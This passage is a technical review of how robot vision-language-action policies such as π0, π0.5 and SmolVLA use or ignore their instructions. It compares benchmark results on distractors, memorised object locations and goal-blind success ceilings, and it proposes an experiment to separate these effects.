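Several studies have varied the number of tasks or objects in a scene, but an extra object can lower success in two ways. If it is the target of some instructions, an agent that ignores the instruction has another candidate to choose from and will fail more often. Whether or not it is ever the target, it can also hide the requested object, resemble it or obstruct the robot. Only the first effect gives an agent a reason to use the instruction.

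It also matters whether extra objects appear during training or only at test. An agent can learn to read the instruction and choose between objects if its training scenes contain several candidates. An object first introduced at test can only reveal that the agent never learned to do this.

### LangGap: more tasks in the same layouts

*LangGap*, a benchmark by Yuchen Hou and Lin Zhao, adds 59 tasks to LIBERO's 40 without adding objects. The new tasks use existing LIBERO layouts but require a different object, a different destination, the other of two identical bowls, or an open drawer. Hou and Zhao checked in the simulator that each new task was possible.

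Without further training, π0.5 succeeded on 93.8% of the original tasks and 21.4% of the new ones. It succeeded on 31.7% of the drawer tasks, 29.3% of the tasks with a different object and 11.0% of the tasks with the other bowl. When only the destination changed, it failed in all 260 episodes.

If the tasks in each layout are equally frequent and mutually exclusive, the goal-blind ceiling for a suite is the number of layouts divided by the number of tasks. We can compare this ceiling with π0.5's success rate across the old and new tasks combined.

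| Suite | Layouts | Tasks, old and new | Goal-blind ceiling | π0.5 | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 10 | 38 | 26% | 30% | 0.05 |
| Object | 10 | 32 | 31% | 57% | 0.38 |
| Goal | 1 | 19 | 5% | 65% | 0.63 |

π0.5 did little better on Spatial than a robot that always carries out the layout's original task. It did best on Goal, the only one of the three suites whose original training data had several tasks per layout. This fits the idea that models learn to read instructions from such data, but the suites also differ in their objects and movements.

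Hou and Zhao then trained π0.5 on some of the new tasks. "Before" and "after" are success rates on the new tasks in each training set.

| Training tasks | Demonstrations | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new | 56 | 3.75% | 90% |
| 5 new, 1 original | 300 | 0% | 28% |
| 5 new, 40 original | about 2,000 | 0% | 4% |
| 16 new | about 2,400 | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| 16 new, 40 original | 4,093 | 26.2% | 27.5% |

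The gain seems to shrink as the number of tasks grows, but the results don't form a dose-response curve, because with one training task the robot can score 90% without reading the instructions. Hou and Zhao attribute that score to memorisation.

The second run is the most relevant. If its six tasks share a layout, a policy that ignores the goal could score at most 20% on the five new tasks, by always doing the same one. The robot scored 28%, but chance could produce the difference between its 14 successes in 50 episodes and the 10 such a policy could get.

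Adding the other 39 original tasks cut the score on the same five tasks to 4%. Hou and Zhao call this dilution. The shared layout presumably still had six tasks, so the incentive to read instructions there was as strong as before. But training still lasted 200,000 steps, so the robot practised each new task far less.

The training in the fourth run must have left the robot bad at the movements as well as at following the instruction, because ignoring the instruction can't alone explain a success rate of 6.2%. The run's 16 tasks come from three suites and therefore from at least three layouts. A robot that ignored the instruction but handled objects well could complete one task in each layout, or at least 19% of the total.

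Training transferred little to tasks outside the training set. Across the 59 new tasks, the model from the last run scored 20.4%, slightly below the 21.4% before training, and its score on the original tasks fell from 93.8% to 85.5%. Hou and Zhao conclude that adding more tasks per layout is not enough without better models and training methods. Their results show that this recipe failed to scale, but not that extra candidates stop helping.

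### More candidates in the training scenes

*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) varied the number of objects in a simulated scene. A robot arm had to grasp one of up to five objects (an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker) placed anywhere on a table. Any object could be the target, so the number of candidates equals the number of objects. The paper tested SmolVLA, a small VLA, after training on 10,000 demonstrations, apparently with a separate model for each number of objects.

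| Objects | Goal-blind ceiling | Grasped the target | Grasped anything | Ended within 5 cm of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 15% | 24% | 38% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 33% | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| 4 | 25% | 2% | 7% | 4% |
| 5 | 20% | 2% | 12% | 4% |

With 100 episodes per row, the differences between 1% and 2% are too small to be meaningful. The only clear change is the drop from one object to two. Emukpere and colleagues attribute it to choosing the wrong target rather than to poor grasping. But a robot that only chose wrongly would still have grasped an object in about 24% of episodes, and this one did so in only 4%. The second object therefore disrupted the movement as well, perhaps because a policy that fails to identify the target moves the arm towards neither object.

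More data did not help. With five objects, the robot grasped the target 2% of the time after 10,000 demonstrations and 1% after 100,000. But when each of the same five objects stayed within its own small region of the table, SmolVLA succeeded 90% of the time. It must have used the instruction, because ignoring it would have limited success to 20%. Five candidates can therefore be enough to make a robot use its instruction, but this also depends on how hard the rest of the task is.

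In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) varied the number of distractors in BabyAI-Text, a version of BabyAI that describes the room in words. They trained two agents on "go to" instructions in rooms with 4, 8 or 16 distractors. One was GFlan-T5, a language model with 780 million parameters that they trained further by reinforcement learning. The other was Symbolic-PPO, a conventional agent that receives BabyAI's usual numbers for each cell. They measured the success rate averaged over all of training, which depends on how quickly an agent learns as well as how well it learns the task.

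Going from 4 to 16 distractors lowered this measure by 14% for GFlan-T5 and 38% for Symbolic-PPO, averaged over two training runs. Carta and colleagues suggest that the language model quickly learns to focus on what is relevant, which is plausible. But adding distractors increased both the number of possible targets and the clutter, and the experiment did not ablate or swap the instruction at each number of distractors. GFlan-T5's smaller drop therefore shows that it learned well in crowded rooms, but does not show that it came to depend more on the instruction.

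The number of objects also doesn't reliably predict the ceiling in these rooms. An agent that took random actions succeeded in 30% of "go to" episodes, although a single guess among the standard room's nine objects would be right only 11% of the time. An agent can reach several objects before time runs out, as in the original BabyAI.

There is better evidence that GFlan-T5 uses the words of the instruction at one of these object counts. It succeeded 82% of the time in the standard rooms, and 74% when Carta and colleagues replaced the names of objects and colours with invented words such as "faze dax". It could therefore match an unfamiliar name in the instruction to the same name in the description of the room.

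### Distractors that appear only at test

Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025), in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, trained real robots on 2,000 demonstrations, each showing one grocery item beside a bin with an instruction to put the item in the bin. Because only one item was present, the robots could learn the task without using the instruction. At test, the table held the target and 0, 1, 4 or 7 distractors, all drawn from the eight training items.

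With no distractors, all the tested VLAs succeeded at least 80% of the time. As the number of distractors rose, the ordinary VLAs' success rates fell below 10%. With four distractors, π0 succeeded 5% of the time, although picking one of the five objects at random would be right 20% of the time. It had evidently not learned to choose the right object, and the clutter probably also disrupted its movements.

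A simpler test without clutter supports the first part of that explanation. When the table held only one object and the instruction named another, π0 and two related models still picked up the object on the table, often more than 75% of the time.

As a remedy, Vo and colleagues propose OBEYED-VLA, which uses a separate vision-language model to find the requested object and blank out the others before the robot's policy receives the image. With four distractors, this raised π0's success rate from 5% to 83%, and to 85% when depth images replaced colour. The system as a whole follows instructions much better, but the policy itself still doesn't need the instruction to choose the object, because the vision-language model has already chosen it. Blanking out the distractors removes both the other possible targets and the visual clutter, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed to the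 improvement.

Other studies add distractors that are never the target, so a policy that ignores the instruction could still succeed every time. In *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation*, Song, Kodagoda and colleagues (2026) asked π0 to put a green spoon on a towel while they added other spoons that differed in properties such as colour. They tried two wordings for the same target and ran 200 episodes for each figure they reported.

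| Other spoons | "Green spoon" | "Spoon with green handle" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 85% |
| 1 | 80% | 74% |
| 2 | 73% | 69% |
| 3 | 68% | 64% |
| 4 | 75% | 57% |

The two columns are intended to differ only in wording. The gap between them is 1 point with no other spoons and 18 points with four, so the wording seems to matter more when there are more similar objects, although the gap is only 4 to 6 points in between. This suggests that π0 is sensitive to phrasing. Neither wording asks for a different spoon, so testing whether π0 could fetch one on request would require changing which spoon the instruction asks for.

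With 18 similar utensils around the spoon, π0 succeeded 43.0% of the time. Painting the utensils out of the camera image raised this to 77.5%, even though they were still on the table. So much of the loss came from seeing the clutter rather than bumping into it. But in a second task, putting a carrot on a plate, a moderate number of distractors slightly improved success.

In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) added 1 to 12 objects to simulated scenes, leaving out any that would make the instruction ambiguous. The average success rates of two robot policies fell, from 71% to 47% for π0 and from 59% to 24% for SpatialVLA. The decline levelled off after about five distractors. A robot guessing among all the objects would have kept getting worse, picking the right one one time in six with five distractors and one time in 13 with twelve, so guessing can't explain the whole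 pattern.

Distractors can also physically obstruct the robot. π0 touched a distractor in 84% of these scenes and finished the task without touching one in only 9%. Success rates alone don't show whether the robot chose the wrong object or knocked something over. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) reports that π0.5 picked up more wrong objects as the number of distractors rose.

A robot can also cope well with distractors because it ignores the instruction. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LIBERO-Plus* that adding unfamiliar objects to LIBERO scenes barely reduced the success rates of several models, including π0, while moving the target reduced them much more. They first took the small effect of added objects as a sign that the models attend to the target. But when they changed the instruction to ask for another object already in the scene, success dropped almost to zero, and the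 robots usually fetched the original object. A robot that reaches for a memorised place is unlikely to be affected by a new object elsewhere. The supplement to *LIBERO-Plus* shows scenes with one to five added objects but doesn't give a success rate for each number.

### What distractors in the training data can teach

Rasouli and colleagues also tested whether training with distractors helps. They trained π0 on a real robot with 42 demonstrations per skill and no distractors, then added 45 demonstrations per skill in cluttered scenes. Success in cluttered test scenes rose from 47% to 65%, and collisions fell from 38% to 27%. The new data more than doubled the number of demonstrations, so some of the gain may have come from having more training data. The robot may also have learned to see the target better or to steer around obstacles, neither of which requires reading the instruction.

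*LIBERO-Plus* made its extra training demonstrations by adding new objects to a scene, replaying the original movements and keeping the successful attempts. The robot saw more objects but never had to fetch the new ones, so adding them could hardly teach it to read instructions. If anything, such data teach it to ignore new objects.

*CAST* (2025) instead adds different instructions, with matching actions, to moments in existing robot recordings, so that the same view is paired with several behaviours. This increases the uncertainty that only the instruction can resolve, without adding objects to the scene.

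### An experiment that would separate the effects

The missing experiment would vary the number of objects and the number of candidate targets independently. For each kind of scene, the table gives the highest success rate an agent can reach without knowing the goal, assuming that all candidates are equally likely to be the target and the agent gets one attempt.

| Objects in the scene | 1 candidate | 2 candidates | 4 candidates | 8 candidates |
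|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | – | – | – |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | – | – |
| 4 | 100% | 50% | 25% | – |
| 8 | 100% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

Moving along a row adds candidates without changing the clutter, and moving down a column adds clutter without changing the ceiling. The experimenter would run every cell with more than one object twice, once with objects that look quite different and once with distractors that share the target's colour or shape, for a total of 19 conditions. Similarity should be controlled because ReaSCAN's comparison suggests that it changes how much of the instruction an agent needs.

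Each condition needs its own trained agent, with the objects' roles and positions shuffled so that no object or place is special. Every target should get the same number of demonstrations and training steps, which *LangGap* did not ensure. A second series of experiments should instead hold the total number of demonstrations and training steps constant, because the totals and the amounts per target can't both stay fixed as candidates are added.

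The main test would be to swap the instruction and record which object the agent touches first, separately from whether it finishes the task. In the one-candidate column, the second instruction has to name an object that the agent has learned to fetch in other scenes. Otherwise, the agent might fail only because it never learned to fetch that object.

Ablating the instruction both during training and at test would complete the set of experiments. Testing every agent in every kind of scene would then separate what agents learn from distractors during training from the difficulty distractors add at test.

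Swap scores should rise along the rows if extra candidates teach the agent to read the instruction, and fall down the columns if clutter only makes the task harder. The rise may be uneven. For an agent trained on rewards, the first extra candidate should matter most, because it causes the largest drop in the reward the agent can earn without reading the instruction. In imitation learning, each doubling of the number of candidates adds one bit to the information the instruction gives about the target.

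Existing studies cover only the edges of this design:

| Study | Objects in a scene | Candidates in training scenes | When the number varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emukpere and colleagues | 1 to 5 | All of them | Apparently training and test |
| Carta and colleagues | 5, 9 or 17 | All of them | Training |
| Vo and colleagues | 1, 2, 5 or 8, besides the bin | One | Test |
| Song and colleagues | Task objects plus 0 to 18 | One | Test |
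| Rasouli and colleagues | Task objects plus 0 to 16 | Apparently one | Test, plus one comparison of training data |
| *LangGap* | As in LIBERO | One or more | Number of training tasks |

In the first two studies, every object is a candidate, so the effect of adding objects can't be separated from the effect of adding candidates. The next three vary the number of objects but always have one candidate. *LangGap* varies the number of candidates while keeping the number of objects fixed, but it also changes the amount of practice and the number of layouts. BabyAI's GoToRedBall and GoToLocal come close to comparing one candidate with many for the same number of objects, but their published comparison measures how much training each takes, not what happens when the instruction changes.

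None of these studies tests two candidates among four objects, or two or four among eight, while holding the rest of the training constant, and none runs both a swap and an ablation at each step. It is therefore still unknown whether a third or an eighth candidate makes an agent depend more on its instruction. Testing this in BabyAI would take little work because its programs can generate both the rooms and the demonstrations, though the experimenter would have to end each episode at the first object the agent reaches.

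## When the agent reads the instruction but does not look for the object

Suppose the ketchup stands at the back left of the table in every training scene that asks for it. A robot can then learn to reach for that spot whenever it is told to "pick up the ketchup", without checking what is there. Adding more targets to each scene does not remove this shortcut. With ten objects in ten fixed places, a goal-blind policy fails because it doesn't know which place to reach for, but a policy that reads the instruction can still succeed every time without being able to tell ketchup from milk.

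### Where the gripper closes

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang and colleagues separated this memorised-place shortcut from the scene shortcut, in which the arm goes wherever the scene's usual task has taken it. In five LIBERO-Object scenes, they tested six VLAs: OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA, SmolVLA, π0, π0.5 and π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs movements as a sequence of tokens. They recorded where the gripper first closed instead of whether the robot finished the task, so clumsy handling afterwards did not affect the result.

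In one test, the researchers left the scene unchanged but asked the robot for a different object in it. Suppose the usual task in a scene is to fetch the butter, and the new instruction is to fetch the orange juice. A robot that relies only on the scene goes to the butter. A robot that uses the instruction only as a label goes to where the orange juice stood in the training scenes for that instruction. Only a robot that looks for the orange juice goes to where it is now. The researchers chose scenes in which these three places were different.

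| Model | Episodes | Scene's usual target | Requested object's training place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

The gripper closed on the requested object in only two of the 1,000 episodes. Unlike the other models, the three π models usually changed their destination to match the new instruction, but they went to where the requested object had been during training, not to the object itself. This shortcut may explain some of the 42% of LIBERO-Object episodes in which Xie and Alanwar found that π0.5 did neither the new task nor the usual one.

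The other test kept the instruction but swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. Five of the models closed the gripper at the requested object's original position in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the object. π0.5 went to the original position in 121 of 200 episodes and to the moved object in 42. In 14 of those 42, the object had moved to the other spot where LIBERO-Object puts its targets, so π0.5 may have gone there only because it had learned that location in training. In the remaining 28, it clearly found the object.

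A robot that reaches for an object's old location after the object has moved may have memorized that location, or it may be repeating the scene's usual task. Moving the object doesn't show which, because both shortcuts take the arm to the same place. π0 and OpenVLA-OFT therefore behave almost identically when the object moves, although only π0 responds to a new instruction.

### Vision helps mainly near the familiar place

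These robots do use their cameras to adjust their movements. Zhang and colleagues moved three LIBERO-Goal objects by various distances and left the original positions empty. The table shows how often four of the models closed the gripper on the requested object.

| Model | Moved less than 20 cm | 20 to 30 cm | More than 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100% | 55% | 24% |
| π0-FAST | 80% | 50% | 3% |
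| π0 | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5% | 2.5% | 0% |

The researchers suggest that the instruction first sends the arm to a familiar place, and that close-up images, especially from the wrist camera, then refine the movement. This refinement can correct for a small displacement of the object but may not redirect the arm across the table.

*LIBERO-PRO* includes a similar test and reports that OpenVLA and π0 fail once the target has moved more than 0.2 "units", and that π0.5 fails beyond about 0.4. It does not define the unit. *RageVLA* (2026) describes the released test files, which move LIBERO-Object targets by 7, 14, 21, 28 or 35 cm. If each 7 cm step corresponds to 0.1 units, 0.2 units is 14 cm and 0.4 is 28 cm, roughly where the other experiment found a sharp decline.

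### Two effects of the same instruction

A robot that returns to where an object used to be may still have located the object. When Zhang and colleagues moved an object, attention in π0.5 from the words for that object to its new location was 6.4 times the average across the image. In the other four models they measured, it was between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average.

Because attention is only indirect evidence, the researchers also blocked connections inside π0.5. Words can influence the model's movements by changing how it processes the image or by feeding directly into the part that produces actions. The table gives results from 200 episodes with moved objects. The first column excludes cases where the object stood in the other usual target spot.

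| Connection blocked | Reached the moved object | Went to its old place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 |
| Words to image | 0 | 112 |
| Words to actions | 64 | 61 |
| Both | 4 | 86 |

Blocking the direct connection from words to actions more than doubled the number of correct choices, even though it gave the robot less access to its instruction. In the original scenes, the robot still made 199 of 200 choices correctly with the connection blocked. This is strong evidence that the direct connection steers the arm towards a memorised place, and that the connection through the image helps it find the object. A further experiment supports this: the image part of π0.5 received a request for orange juice while the action part received a request for a different object. In 16 of 50 episodes, the arm went to the place where that other object had been during training, which it never did when both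 parts received the original request.

The separation is incomplete because the words that reach the action part already contain information from the image. It also does not hold for every model. With π0's direct connection blocked, 198 of 200 grasps still went to the old place.

The researchers turned the two effects into a correction that needs no retraining:

$$\tilde v = v + 5v_g - v_d$$

Here *v* is the movement that π0.5 would normally make, *v_g* is the contribution of the words through the image, and *v_d* is their direct contribution. On LIBERO-Object with swapped positions, the method raised the share of episodes in which the robot reached the right object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and task success from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The method can only strengthen an ability the model already has, so it did not help with the barbecue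 sauce, whose name attracted little attention to the right object.

Strengthening the whole instruction can make the shortcut worse. One method, which Fang and colleagues used on LIBERO-CF, exaggerates the difference between acting with and without the instruction. It reduced correct reaches for a moved can of alphabet soup from 21 to 5 out of 50, and the gripper mostly closed on the butter, which now stood in the soup's old place. The method helped with some other objects, and the average reach rate across three suites barely changed (61.1% with it, 62.6% without).

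### LIBERO-PRO's two changes

Two of the ways *LIBERO-PRO* alters LIBERO tasks bear on this problem. The position change swaps the positions of objects and keeps the instruction, while the task change keeps the scene and names a different object in the instruction. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) explains that the benchmark's "object" change substitutes unfamiliar versions of the objects without asking for a different target.

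Xu and colleagues compared several models on both changes. Their method, APT, first trains the movement-producing part of the model without language, then adds the instructions. One version keeps the pretrained vision-language model frozen, and the other fine-tunes it. CaP-X uses a language model to write programs that call learned robot skills. Each cell gives success with swapped positions, then with a new object in the instruction. The means are calculated from the published scores.

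| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| π0 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| π0.5 | 20% / 1% | 17% / 1% | 38% / 0% | 8% / 1% | 21% / 1% |
| LangForce | 11% / 48% | 10% / 10% | 4% / 11% | 2% / 15% | 7% / 21% |
| CaP-X | 12% / 14% | 22% / 18% | 26% / 17% | – | 20% / 16% |
| APT, frozen | 44% / 48% | 7% / 10% | 23% / 11% | 6% / 3% | 20% / 18% |
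| APT, fine-tuned | 62% / 62% | 24% / 17% | 10% / 20% | 12% / 12% | 27% / 28% |

LangForce does much better than π0.5 when the instruction changes but worse on every suite when the objects move. Xu and colleagues suggest that LangForce makes actions depend so heavily on language that the model underuses the visual cues it needs to adapt to a new layout.

Another possibility is that LangForce learns the wrong link between language and action. Lian and colleagues reward the model when its action helps predict the instruction. If the ketchup is always in the same place in training, reaching for that place predicts the instruction just as well as reaching for the ketchup itself. The objective could therefore strengthen the shortcut of reaching for a memorised place, much as exaggerating the whole instruction did for the soup. Recording where LangForce's gripper closes would help test this, but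 the table gives only task success.

The difference may also have little to do with LangForce's objective. Lian and colleagues built LangForce on Qwen3-VL, while π0.5 has a different backbone and much broader robot training. π0.5 already directed attention to moved objects before its LIBERO training, so its advantage when objects move may come from that earlier stage. LangForce also passes information to its action module through only 64 learned tokens, which might lose some positional detail. A fairer comparison would use the same Qwen model with and without the LangForce objective, but the table doesn't include the version without it.

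Even LangForce's advantage on new instructions is uncertain. It averages 23% on the task changes for Spatial, Object and Goal. When Zhang and colleagues ran π0.5 on the same changes, it succeeded in 29.6% of episodes, whereas the table above implies less than 1%. The reason for this discrepancy is unclear. In the same retest, APT scored 30.9% on the task changes, about the same as π0.5, but only 18.8% with swapped positions, against 31.7% for π0.5. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) uses a corrected version of the program that loads LIBERO-PRO, which is another reason to be careful when comparing scores from different papers.

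The retest suggests that repeating training movements can still work when the task changes, although Xu and colleagues say it fails under both changes. π0 almost never succeeded on LIBERO-Object when the target moved, yet it succeeded in 55% of LIBERO-Spatial episodes with new instructions. In many of these instructions, the target is a bowl in a place that another training task used, such as on the stove. An arm that has learned to go to the stove when the instruction mentions it can therefore succeed without looking for the bowl. On LIBERO-Object, all of π0's successes with new instructions came from one of the ten, whose target was the alphabet soup. Presumably the soup already stood in its usual place in that scene.

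### Removing the regularities step by step

Emukpere and colleagues varied how predictable each object's position was during training and testing. Their robot had to grasp one of the five objects described earlier. In the first three settings, each object had its own region of the table, and the regions grew larger from one setting to the next. In the last setting, any object could appear anywhere. The table shows how often the robot grasped the right object, how often it grasped any object, and how often it ended within 5 cm of the right one.

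| Model | Where each object could appear | Right object grasped | Any object grasped | Within 5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 4 × 6 cm region | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | 8 × 12 cm region | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| SmolVLA | 12 × 16 cm region | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | Anywhere on a 35 × 50 cm area | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| π0.5 | 12 × 16 cm region | 10% | 11% | 60% |
| π0.5 | Anywhere on a 35 × 50 cm area | 4% | 13% | 11% |

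Training data also differed between settings, from 500 demonstrations for the 8 × 12 cm regions to 10,000 for the last setting. SmolVLA's collapse in the last setting is more striking because it was trained on far more demonstrations there than for the medium and large regions.

Ignoring height, an arm that always went to the centre of a 4 × 6 cm region would be within 5 cm of the object every time, so the first 100% requires no visual search. In a 12 × 16 cm region, going to the centre would work only about 41% of the time if the object were equally likely to be anywhere in it. SmolVLA's 100% therefore means it also used the images to find the object within its region. As in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, the model seems to select a place from the instruction and use vision to correct its movement near that place.

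The drop in grasping success from small to medium regions has a different cause. The robot still ended near the right object 93% of the time, so it mostly had trouble with the grasp. More demonstrations raised success there slightly, from 37% to 42%.

Emukpere and colleagues also tested new combinations of object and place. They went back to small regions, trained with each object in three of the five regions, and tested it in the other two. SmolVLA ended near the requested object 100% of the time in familiar combinations and 2% in new ones. Successful grasps fell from 44% to zero, but the robot still grasped some object in 31% of episodes.

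Because each object had three possible regions in training, the instruction alone did not determine where SmolVLA should go. The model must have used the image to choose a region, but what it learned did not generalise to new combinations. If each region also held three different objects, the training scenes had only 12 or 13 possible arrangements of the five objects, few enough for the model to memorise. Some variation in position is therefore not enough to teach a robot a general way to find the named object.

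### Making both sources insufficient

The goal-blind ceiling has a counterpart for a policy that reads the instruction but can't see the scene. Let *x* be the target's place, *ℓ* the instruction and *u(ℓ)* the share of episodes in which that instruction occurs. If going to the right place is enough to succeed, the best that such a policy can do is

$$C_{\text{instruction}} = \sum_\ell u(\ell)\max_x P(x \mid \ell)$$

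An agent that reads the instruction but does not look for the object can reach 100% success if the instruction always determines where to go. A goal-blind agent, which sees the scene but not the instruction, can do the same if the scene always determines the target. A training set therefore makes both the instruction and the scene necessary only if the target can't always be predicted from the scene alone and its position can't always be predicted from the instruction alone.

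The second condition matters for learning for the same reason as the first. The inequality that limited what a policy could learn from words also works in the other direction, with *s* for the scene:

$$I(s; x \mid \ell) \le H(x \mid \ell)$$

If each instruction always goes with the same place, the right side is zero. Once the instruction is known, the scene adds no information about where the arm should go, so the model can fit the demonstrations without locating the object.

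A ball, a box and two places, left and right, are enough to show how the conditions work. There are four possible episodes:

| Layout | Instruction | Correct place |
|---|---|---|
| Ball left, box right | "ball" | Left |
| Ball left, box right | "box" | Right |
| Box left, ball right | "ball" | Right |
| Box left, ball right | "box" | Left |

A designer can include all four episodes or only some. The next table shows the best success rate for a policy that sees only the scene and for one that reads only the instruction, assuming the included episodes are equally common.

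| Episodes included | Scene only | Instruction only |
|---|---|---|
| One layout, one instruction | 100% | 100% |
| One layout, both instructions | 50% | 100% |
| Both layouts, one instruction | 100% | 50% |
| Both layouts, each with its own instruction | 100% | 100% |
| Both layouts, both instructions with each | 50% | 50% |

When only the instruction changes, as in LIBERO-Goal, the robot can't tell from the scene alone what to do, but it can still learn to go left whenever it reads "ball" instead of looking for the ball. Changing only the layout, as in BabyAI's GoToRedBall, stops the robot from relying on a memorised location, but it can ignore the instruction because the ball is always the target.

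The fourth row resembles LIBERO-Object, in that the layout and the instruction vary together. If the ball is on the left whenever the instruction is "ball", and the box is on the left whenever the instruction is "box", the robot can succeed by always going left. Randomising the layout and the instruction independently, as in the last row, removes all of these shortcuts, so a policy has to combine the two to do better than chance. BabyAI's GoToLocal randomises the positions and the target on a larger scale.

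Even in the last row, a robot could memorise the correct answer to each of the four episodes without learning what a ball looks like in general. Five objects in five places allow 120 layouts and 600 combinations of layout and instruction, which makes memorising harder but not impossible. To check for memorisation, the designer can keep some combinations of object and place out of training, as Emukpere and colleagues did, and record where the arm goes when those combinations first appear.

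Meeting both conditions also doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the task. When objects could appear anywhere on the table, neither the scene nor the instruction was enough by itself. SmolVLA still almost always failed, partly because it had trouble grasping even a single object at an unpredictable position.
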